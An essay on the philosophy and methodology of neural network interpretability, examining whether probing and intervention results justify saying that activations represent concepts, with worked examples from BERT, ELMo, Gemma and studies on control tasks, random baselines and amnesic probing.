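# Can reading a neural network's activations as concepts be justified?

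## What it means to say that an activation represents a concept

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Training produces billions of numbers that no engineer chose or labeled, so researchers look for states inside the network that they can describe in ordinary words. They may report, for example, that one pattern of activity represents the plural and another represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Other work relies on such claims, including attempts to detect when a model is lying by reading its internal states. Whether these claims are justified depends on what "represents" means, and researchers use the word in more than one way.

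### From words to a prediction

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, gives the example of a language model that receives the words "The man with the children" and has to predict what comes next. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word here is one token, the model looks up five lists of numbers, one for the token at each position. Each list is typically several thousand numbers long. Each layer of the network in turn then revises these lists.

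Each layer has two components. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At every position it computes a "query", compares the query with a "key" from that position and each earlier one, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. It then mixes in information from those positions in those proportions. The second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately: it expands the list into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original length. Neither component overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to the list, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field (leaving aside a rescaling step), the computation is a running sum:

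*list after this layer = list after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output*

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes at some layer while processing an input. A typical example is the contents of the residual stream at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The model therefore has to choose between "is" and "are" using the activation at "children", a plural noun, even though the subject is three positions earlier. If it reliably chooses correctly, that activation must differ in some way between singular and plural subjects.

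An activation of four thousand numbers is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. A simple way to find a direction is to collect activations for many sentences with a singular subject and many with a plural one, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies this method, known as mass-mean probing, to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. To find where a new sentence falls along the direction, we multiply each number in its activation by the corresponding number in the direction and add up the products.

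Researchers associate concepts with directions rather than single neurons partly because individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, as Barez and colleagues explain. The more general idea is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version given in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), each concept *c* has its own vector *e(c)*, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts it captures. In the best-known case, from Templeton and colleagues in 2024, turning up one vector component made a model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The hypothesis may not hold everywhere. Some concepts seem to lie on low-dimensional surfaces instead of straight lines, and a model may also encode refusal outside the direction that steers it towards or away from refusing requests.

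### Vehicle and content

Interpretability papers often call the things they find "features", but the word has two meanings. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of both from a 2020 paper on image networks by Olah and colleagues. That paper sometimes uses "feature" for a part of the network, connected to other parts by weights, and sometimes for something in the picture, such as a dog's head.

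Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, which might be an activation pattern or a position along a direction, and the content is what it represents. In the example, the vehicle would be some part of the activation at "children", and the content would be that the subject is singular. The vehicle need not resemble the content. A blue line on a map can represent a river without being wet, and the list of numbers that makes up the activation is not itself singular or plural.

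Confusing a representation's content (what it represents) with its vehicle (what in the network carries it) makes it hard to say what an experiment is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of questions about each. One question about content is whether language models represent causal facts about the world or only how words are distributed in text. Researchers studying vehicles might ask whether a representation is carried by one neuron or by a direction across many, and they could answer that in full detail while being wrong about the content.

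Vehicles and contents also don't correspond one to one. Harding points out that the same activations could carry information both about whether the nouns "man" and "children" are singular or plural and about the complete grammatical structure of the sentence. She also takes the natural vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations that a network produces across a task's inputs, because a single list of numbers carries information only as one of the values that the network could have produced.

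### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, people commonly call intermediate activations "representations". *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) defines representations slightly more fully, as transformed versions of the input that capture information relevant to later tasks. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the most permissive definition, that any non-constant function of the data represents the data. Under this definition, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement.

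In this thin sense, every activation that varies with the input is a representation. This definition lets researchers study, for instance, how cleanly a layer separates one factor in the input from another, without first settling what a representation really is. But because it covers every such activation, calling a particular one a representation explains very little about what the network does.

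Philosophers of cognitive science use "representation" in a stronger sense, to mean a state whose content helps to explain the system's behaviour. Harding ties this to the counterfactual that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. In the example, the claim would be that the model predicts "is" because an activation represents the subject as singular. That could be false even if the activation differs sharply between singular and plural subjects, since the difference might not affect the later layers.

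A paper can start with the thin sense of "represent" and end with language that sounds like the explanatory sense. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) probes the "internal representations" of several models, meaning the activations from every layer. For each layer, the researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the relation between concepts from the activations, and record its accuracy on examples held back from training. They then average the layer numbers, weighted by accuracy, and describe this "center of mass" as capturing how "representational strength" is distributed through the network.

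By this point the word has changed its meaning. Representational strength sounds like a fact about how much the model makes of the relation at a given layer. The figure is an average over the successes of an outside classifier. Consider a network of 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, in which the probe does no better than chance at any layer. If chance accuracy is the same throughout, the center of mass comes out at 15.5, the exact middle of the network, and it would come out at 15.5 again if the probe were perfect at every layer. (The paper also reports mean and peak accuracy, which would tell these two cases apart.)

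A defender could reply that the phrase was only meant to describe where the information is easy to access. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate level between merely carrying information and using it. At this level, the information is in a format that the rest of the system could use, whether or not it does. On this reading, the claim about strength is defensible, but it doesn't establish what the model does with the relation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a concept can be decodable without the model relying on it for its predictions.

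*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a "neuron representation" as a function from inputs to activation values. It then reports a common practical criterion under which a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. The noun "representation", defined this way, implies very little, but most readers will take the verb "represents" to imply more.

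### Harding's three criteria

To see what the explanatory sense requires, suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. The hypothesis is that some activation between input and output represents the subject as singular. (Harding credits this version of the example to an anonymous referee. In her own, a model called BERT fills a gap in the sentence and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave".)

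Harding draws three criteria from the philosophical literature. The activations must carry information about the property, here whether the subject is singular or plural. The system must use that information to perform its task, here predicting the verb. And the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

The requirement that a representation can be mistaken matters because much of the point of explaining a model is to explain its failures. If a model continued "The man with the children" with "are", one natural explanation would be that it had represented the subject as plural, perhaps because of the nearer noun. That explanation needs a state that can be wrong about number, which is different from a state that carries no information about number. A state can also carry information without being capable of error, as green leaves carry information about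 past sunshine. Error also needs a standard, which Harding supplies by stipulating the task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Whether a network's training could supply that standard without the stipulation is a question for theories of content.

Harding offers her three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, because different philosophical accounts will fill them in differently. In a footnote, she adds that researchers could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say without this caveat that a pattern of activations that meets all three can be called a representation. This seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but it omits Harding's admission that the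 criteria do little to explain what makes content determinate. Evidence for all three might therefore not settle whether an activation represents a singular subject or something that nearly always accompanies one.

### Properties, concepts and beliefs

The hypothesis about "The man with the children" is fairly modest. It is that a component of the network represents a property of the input, not that the model as a whole thinks anything about grammar.

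Saying that an activation represents a concept implies that what it represents is reusable. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts, and they allow that some concepts in a network may have no human name. An activation that tracked the grammatical number of the subject only in sentences beginning "The man with" would be a poor candidate. Even if the activation tracked number across all sorts of sentences, it wouldn't follow that the model has the concept of the singular in the way a student of grammar does. The student can explain the term, apply it to an unfamiliar language and reason with it. Similarly, cells in the visual cortex respond to edges even in people who have never thought about edges.

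Saying that a model has a belief is a stronger claim still. A belief has a whole proposition as its content, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and it involves taking that proposition to be true. Williams and colleagues contrast believing that the house is on fire with intending that it should be, which is a very different attitude to the same proposition. They also recount how researchers moved quickly from finding information about propositions to attributing beliefs. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell presented evidence that a probe could read the truth or falsity of statements from a model's activations, and described the project as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes had often picked up on features that only correlated with truth in the training examples, and that a state must cause suitable behaviour to count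 as a belief. Marks and Tegmark then built better datasets and showed that altering activations along the directions they had found led models to treat false statements as true and vice versa.

That result answers much of the objection, but it doesn't quite establish belief. The truth of a statement in the prompt is again a property of the input, and a model might track it to continue a lying character's speech. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four requirements for judging how belief-like a representation is, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

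### Three questions to keep apart

People who dispute a claim such as "this activation represents the subject as singular" may disagree about whether the activation represents anything at all, in the explanatory sense, or about what it represents. The first question can be answered without answering the second. Baker and colleagues report that investigators identified neural states that support a frog's detection of prey but could not determine their content, which is still in dispute. Similarly, researchers might show beyond doubt that a language model's later layers depend on a certain direction to select the verb, and still disagree about whether that direction represents a singular subject or a singular verb to come.

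The remaining question is how an interpreter could know what an activation represents. The facts that give an activation its content need not be the evidence an interpreter uses to identify that content. A forged banknote is a forgery because of who printed it, yet a cashier can usually spot one with a lamp and no knowledge of the printer. Similarly, an activation might owe its content to the network's training, and an interpreter might still be able to read it correctly without knowing how the training went. Or the evidence inside the network might be too thin for that. An argument about what gives an activation its content does not settle which of these is true.

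## What it shows that a concept can be decoded

Harding's first criterion is that the activations carry information about the property, and the usual evidence for this is a successful probe. To test whether the activation at "children" carries information about the subject's number, a researcher would run the model on several thousand sentences like "The man with the children", record the activation at one layer and position for each, and label each recording "singular" or "plural". The probe takes an activation and assigns a probability to each label. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, to make the correct labels more probable.

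The researcher then tests the probe on sentences outside its training set. Without this step the result would mean very little, because a linear probe with four thousand inputs has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of four thousand sentences, even a random one. Harding counts a probe as successful when its average loss on the new sentences falls below some threshold.

### From a probe's loss to bits of information

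The loss is cross-entropy. For each sentence, it is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. If the probe assigns 50% to the correct label, the loss is 1 bit. At 87% it is about 0.2 bits, and at 1% it is more than 6 bits.

Write *Z* for the property and *h* for the activation. The mutual information between them is

*I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)*

*H(Z)* is the entropy of the property, meaning how uncertain we are about the label before seeing the activation. If half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, it is 1 bit. *H(Z|h)* is the average uncertainty that remains for a reader who sees the activation and knows the probability of each label given that activation.

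Nobody knows *H(Z|h)* for a real network, but a probe puts a ceiling on it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the probe's expected loss into two parts:

*expected loss = H(Z|h) + average divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones*

The divergence (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The expected loss therefore can't be smaller than *H(Z|h)*, and it follows that

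*I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss*

So if the property has 1 bit of entropy and the probe has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it. (A test set only gives an estimate of the expected loss, so the 0.8 has a margin of error too.)

A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information. An expected loss of 0.9 bits shows that there are at least 0.1 bits of information, and a better probe might find the other 0.9. Even when a probe fails completely, the information may be present. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, because it gives the tightest bound.

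They applied this to parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in BERT, the model in Harding's own example. In English, the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carried roughly 3.38 bits or more of information about the labels. A probe that saw only a fixed vector for each word, the same in every sentence, had a loss of 0.39 bits. Using BERT's activations, which vary with the sentence, reduced the loss by only 0.16 bits, or about 4% of the labels' entropy. In six of the eleven languages tested, the probe on BERT did the same as or slightly worse than the one on fixed vectors. BERT's activations also identify the word, so they can't carry less information than the fixed vectors, and the shortfall must come from the probes.

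### The information was already in the input

There is a more basic objection to treating this kind of result as a discovery about the network. The network computes its activations from the input and from nothing else that varies between sentences. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, a function of the input can't carry more information about a property than the input does:

*I(Z;input) ≥ I(Z;h)*

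Pimentel and colleagues argue that a network's activations carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, as long as no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. Under this mild assumption, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. We can know this without training a probe, and it would be equally true of an encrypted copy of the sentence. They argue that with perfect probes, we would learn about language from probing but nothing about the network.

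This result concerns the activations for the whole sentence. Decoding from a single position can show a little more. If a probe at "children" can decode the subject's number, attention must have moved information there from an earlier position. But attention with random weights would also move some information, so the probe's success alone is weak evidence that the network has learned anything about subjects.

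### Limiting the decoder

The main reply is that we should measure how much information a limited decoder can extract, rather than the total. Suppose the input is two random bits and the property is whether they differ. The input determines the answer, so it carries 1 bit of information about the property. But a linear probe on the two bits can do no better than guess, because neither bit alone predicts the answer and no weighted sum of the two separates the cases. Now suppose a layer computes whether the bits differ and writes the answer to a neuron. The total information is still 1 bit, but a linear probe can now extract all of it. This change is a fact about the network, whose layer made the information easier to use.

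Harding mentions a formal version of this idea, called "usable information", which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It measures information relative to a chosen family of decoders, such as all linear ones. The data processing objection no longer applies, since processing can make information more usable even though it can't create any. But the amount measured depends on the choice of family, and that choice needs a justification.

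Harding argues that a probe should be a plausible stand-in for how the rest of the network decodes the information. She suggests that the probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same kind should do as well. The case for linearity is clear if the rest of the network is linear. Transformers aren't, but each attention or MLP component begins with a linear operation on the (rescaled) activations, and Harding cites some empirical evidence that decoding in such networks might be linear. She treats both constraints as defaults that can be overridden.

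This justification seems right for linearity, though a later MLP layer could compute whether two bits differ. So a failed linear probe doesn't show that the network can't use the information. The justification gives less support to the size constraint, because later layers don't necessarily use the smallest decoder that would work.

A better reason to prefer small probes is that the less computation a probe does, the more the network or the input must already have made the concept easy to decode. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that if the decoder is extremely complex, its success shows only that the input contained enough information and that the network didn't destroy it. But simplicity is hard to measure. Pimentel and colleagues note that a probe with a single hidden layer can represent any reasonable function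 if the layer is wide enough, so the number of layers isn't an adequate measure.

### Findings that the data make trivial

A linear probe might also succeed because the input was already in a convenient form. Li and colleagues say that a network's state contains a "world model" when a simple function can extract from that state a simplified picture of whatever produced the data. To exclude such cases, they count the world model as *learned* only if no comparably simple function can extract the same picture directly from the input.

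This rules out more than one might expect, because simple counts of which words occur near each other already have a rough linear structure that reflects gender, geography and much else. Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of places and dates inside language models in 2023, but Li and colleagues say more work would have been needed to show that the networks had learned them in this sense. Their other example is a system whose state consists of *n* changing numbers, only one of which we can observe. By a theorem of Takens, a window of *2n + 1* successive observations will usually contain a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. A network given seven consecutive inputs might therefore seem to have reconstructed three variables that the inputs already contained.

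Li and colleagues apply a similar condition to the output, calling a world model *emergent* if no simple function can read it off what the network produces. The subject's grammatical number in "The man with the children" would often fail this condition. If the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, anyone can read the subject's number from the output, and it would be strange if the last few layers didn't contain it.

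I think these conditions test whether the network deserves credit for a finding and whether the finding is surprising, not whether the network represents the concept. A state could represent something that was easy to read from the input, or that the task forced the network to compute, and still play the explanatory role Harding has in mind. A trivial finding can therefore be true even though it is poor evidence of learning.

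### Control tasks

Researchers need to know how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed giving the probe a second task, called a control task, with no linguistic content. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

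They tested this on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP probe could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point.

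Hewitt and Liang also ran the probes on a network with random weights. It received ELMo's trained vectors for individual words but had learned nothing about how words combine.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy | MLP probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
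| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

A linear probe is barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained network with random weights, and an MLP probe is less accurate. Hewitt and Liang argue from the selectivity figures that the probes succeed for different reasons, because on the untrained network they rely on the word's identity, which is harder to recover from ELMo's second layer. Training made an obvious difference on a harder task, finding which other word each word grammatically depends on. The simplest probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

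Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy, and say that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. This seems too strong to me, because a linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on the untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a real part of knowing a language. They also object that the control removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting ("love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always gets the same tag).

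*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The problem is the measure's assumption that activations can't encode random labels, so only the probe could have learned them. The labels in a control task depend entirely on the word's identity, and activations carry plenty of information about that.

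*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tries to avoid the problem by replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number includes the bits needed to learn or describe the probe. Memorising labels makes the message longer, so researchers have less need to tune the probe for selectivity.

The best control depends on which shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the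 same position, which a probe can't tell apart by position alone. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out every other shortcut.

### Dead salmon and random networks

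In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the salmon's brain where activity was significantly related to the task. A brain scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. At the conventional 5% threshold, 10,000 tests of pure noise will yield about 500 false positives.

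*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this with better than trivial accuracy. The paper concedes that a standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The harder cases are results that are well above chance but not well above what a random network gives.

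The remedy for those is to run the whole method again on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If *B* is the number of random networks, then

*p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)*

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or just under 0.01. The paper tried this on three well-known kinds of finding:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks, though the later layers showed an upward trend.
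- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **The location of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model.** Here the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. A linear probe on the word vectors alone already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the randomised layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on it slightly, and by the end the difference was highly significant.

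These models are small and fairly old, and larger ones might do better. A failure to beat random networks also doesn't show that the information is missing. The paper warns against concluding that most layers of BERT lack information about parts of speech, since much of it is available in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers. The test isolates the contribution of training. For places, it isolates only the contribution of training to the layers above the word vectors, and the geographic information in those vectors was also learned.

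Different controls test different claims. Researchers can randomise one block of the network, compare the network with a partly trained checkpoint, shuffle the labels, or rotate the space of activations at random. A random rotation would not test a claim about directions, because an ordinary linear probe can learn the rotated direction, but it would be a good test of a claim that one particular neuron stands for a concept.

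More broadly, the paper proposes treating an interpretation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will score errors. For a probe, the question is what the property is given the activations, the candidate explanations might be linear functions, and the score is the loss. Researchers should then report how uncertain the result is, whether other explanations fit equally well, and which alternatives it performed better than. Two probes can have the same accuracy but pick out different directions, and researchers should then report that the data support either.

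The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, including smaller probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies, which researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that better methods will fix these problems without a general statistical framework. I find the reply persuasive for claims that a paper presents as findings, but it matters less for exploratory work, which the proposal exempts. Random networks also cause problems for sparse autoencoders and, in a different form, for causal abstraction.

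### Agreement between networks

If two networks with different training organise the same inputs in the same way, both may have learned something about the world. This is another kind of informational evidence, and it doesn't require a probe or a list of labels. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their activations become more alike, even between image models and text models, because they all approximate the same underlying reality.

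In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) explain how such comparisons work. Researchers give two networks the same set of inputs and compute, for each network, how similar its activations are for each pair of inputs. The more closely the two tables of similarities match, the more aligned the networks are. Researchers compare similarities rather than individual neurons because neuron 12 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in the other. Huh and colleagues found that alignment grew as models got larger and performed better.

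Size can produce this effect by itself. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens. The first is through width, the length of the activation lists. Some popular measures compare the overall structure of the two spaces, and on these, the score that two unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs. Width affects measures based on nearest neighbours much less. Two unrelated networks will agree on about 1% of each input's 10 nearest neighbours among 1,001 inputs, however wide the networks are.

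The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks will tend to have a higher top score even if they have no real similarity.

The correction shuffles one network's inputs so that, for example, its activation for a picture is paired with the other network's activation for an unrelated caption. Repeating this many times shows what scores to expect when the activations are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues set any score below a high percentile of the shuffled scores to zero and rescaled the rest. Where the original analysis reported the highest score across layers, they also used the highest score across layers in the shuffled data.

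After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall structure. Agreement on which inputs are near each other remained significant, even between images and text, but agreement on the distances between neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared overall geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks kinds of agreement from weak to strong. It places the Platonic claim at the top and neighbour overlap, the evidence for that claim, near the bottom.

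Landau and Keren take the reanalysis to show that larger models offer more chances for spurious correlations between activations and the properties they supposedly represent. Gröger and colleagues didn't quite test this, since they compared networks with each other and not with any property. But Landau and Keren's main argument doesn't depend on it. Even perfect alignment would show only that two networks treat the same inputs as similar, not in what respect the inputs are similar. If two language models both put "The man with the children" close to "The dog near the trees" and far from "The men with the child", their tables of similarities would look the same whether the models represented a singular subject or an upcoming singular verb.

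## What it shows that the network uses the information

Even if training has made a concept easy to decode, the later layers might not use it. Harding's second criterion is that the system uses the information to perform its task. A probe can't show this, because it only reads the activations. Researchers have to intervene by changing the activations during a run and see how the output changes.

Harding states the test as a counterfactual. Suppose we reduce the information that an activation carries about one property and leave the activation otherwise unchanged. If the output gets worse in the way we should expect from losing that information, the network was using it.

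In the running example, the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model relies on information about the subject's number, removing that information should leave it no basis for choosing between the two forms, and the probabilities should move to about 50% each. This result would support the claim that the model uses the information. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output might well be worse, but the model still prefers the singular by 99 to 1. Only the tense has changed, so the intervention must have damaged something other than number.

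Another check uses sentences where number is irrelevant. After "The man with the children will", the next verb has the same form whether the subject is singular or plural, so removing the information about number should not make the network's predictions worse. If it does, Harding would take this as evidence that the intervention also disturbed other information.

### Why "leave the rest unchanged" is only an approximation

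Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the subject's number, so Harding again uses probes as stand-ins. Write *h* for the activation, *a(h)* for the activation after the intervention, and *g* for a probe that predicts number. The intervention must make the probe less certain:

*H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))*

Here *H* is the entropy of the probe's probabilities. The condition has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble how the later layers decode the property. Probes for every other property should make nearly the same predictions as before.

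No experiment can fully meet this second condition. Researchers can't train a probe for every other property, especially one that people have no name for. The properties also share the same list of numbers, so if the directions for grammatical number and sentence structure overlap, deleting one will partly delete the other.

Harding describes how this could produce a false positive. A researcher removes the information about grammatical number from BERT's activations, and BERT then gives "waves" and "wave" roughly equal probability, as predicted. But the intervention has also scrambled the information about which words depend on which, and BERT might have been using that instead. So the result isn't conclusive unless we know what else the intervention changed.

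Researchers can still get closer to the ideal. Probes take little compute to train once the activations are saved, so it makes sense to check many other properties, including ones that seem unlikely to matter. Researchers can also use the smallest intervention that has the intended effect, or test on sentences that have only one of two properties that usually occur together.

As a further safeguard, researchers can compare the targeted intervention with random ones of the same size, for instance by moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. If this disturbs the other probes as much as the targeted change did, the targeted change was no more disruptive than any change of that size. If random changes make the model equally bad at choosing verbs, the experiment hasn't shown that removing number in particular did the damage.

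Intervening in an early layer may also leave the output unchanged even though the network was using the information, because backup mechanisms in later layers can make up for the loss.

### Removing what a probe can find

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran an early version of this test. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

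As a baseline, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after deleting the property | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
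| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows show the clearest gap between what a probe can decode and what BERT uses. A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information made BERT very slightly better at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the end. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by deletion, though six is too few to say much about a general trend.

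The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech also looks good. With 12 part-of-speech classes, deleting the property lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by only about 4.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the 87-point fall in accuracy implies. BERT's activations have only 768 numbers, and deleting 738 random directions lowered accuracy by almost 82 points. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the last step. Accuracy then reached about 93% or higher for the other properties but only 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the deletion had also removed other information.

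In these runs BERT could see the word it was predicting, which is why its accuracy started at 94%. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at about 57%. Deleting grammatical relations then left accuracy at 4.7%, the same as random deletion, so this version of the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses them. Deleting phrase boundaries, however, now did slightly more harm than random deletion. Whether a network "uses" a property can therefore depend on the task.

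Harding points out that this method is both too weak and too strong for her test. It removes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property. It is also designed to make the probe completely uncertain, when her condition requires only that the probe become less certain. Deleting whole directions to do this can affect other properties that share them.

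Elazar and colleagues cite a related 2020 result by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encode linguistic properties even when the task doesn't require them. This result and amnesic probing both undermine the inference from "a probe can decode it" to "the model relies on it", though neither shows that the conclusion is always false.

### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to a probe for truth. They gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, and told it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to each. The probe separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers wanted to know which parts of the probe's direction affected the model's answer.

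The researchers broke the direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

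They then subtracted features from the activations, 16 at a time. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped 6.1% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly on both lists flipped 12.1%, although this removed less than half as much of the activation by size and shifted the probe's reading much less. So the features that most affected the probe were not the ones that most affected the model's answers.

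The probe had still found something relevant, since removing its whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. When the researchers chose 16 features by both how strongly they were active and how closely they aligned with the probe, removing them flipped 17.6%. The finding is therefore narrower than the title suggests. A probe's weights don't by themselves identify which components the model relies on, even when the probe's direction as a whole affects behaviour.

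Removing 16 random features flipped under 1% of the answers, but this is a weak baseline because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing. Comparing the two sets of relevant features is more informative because removing either one takes away a substantial part of the activation.

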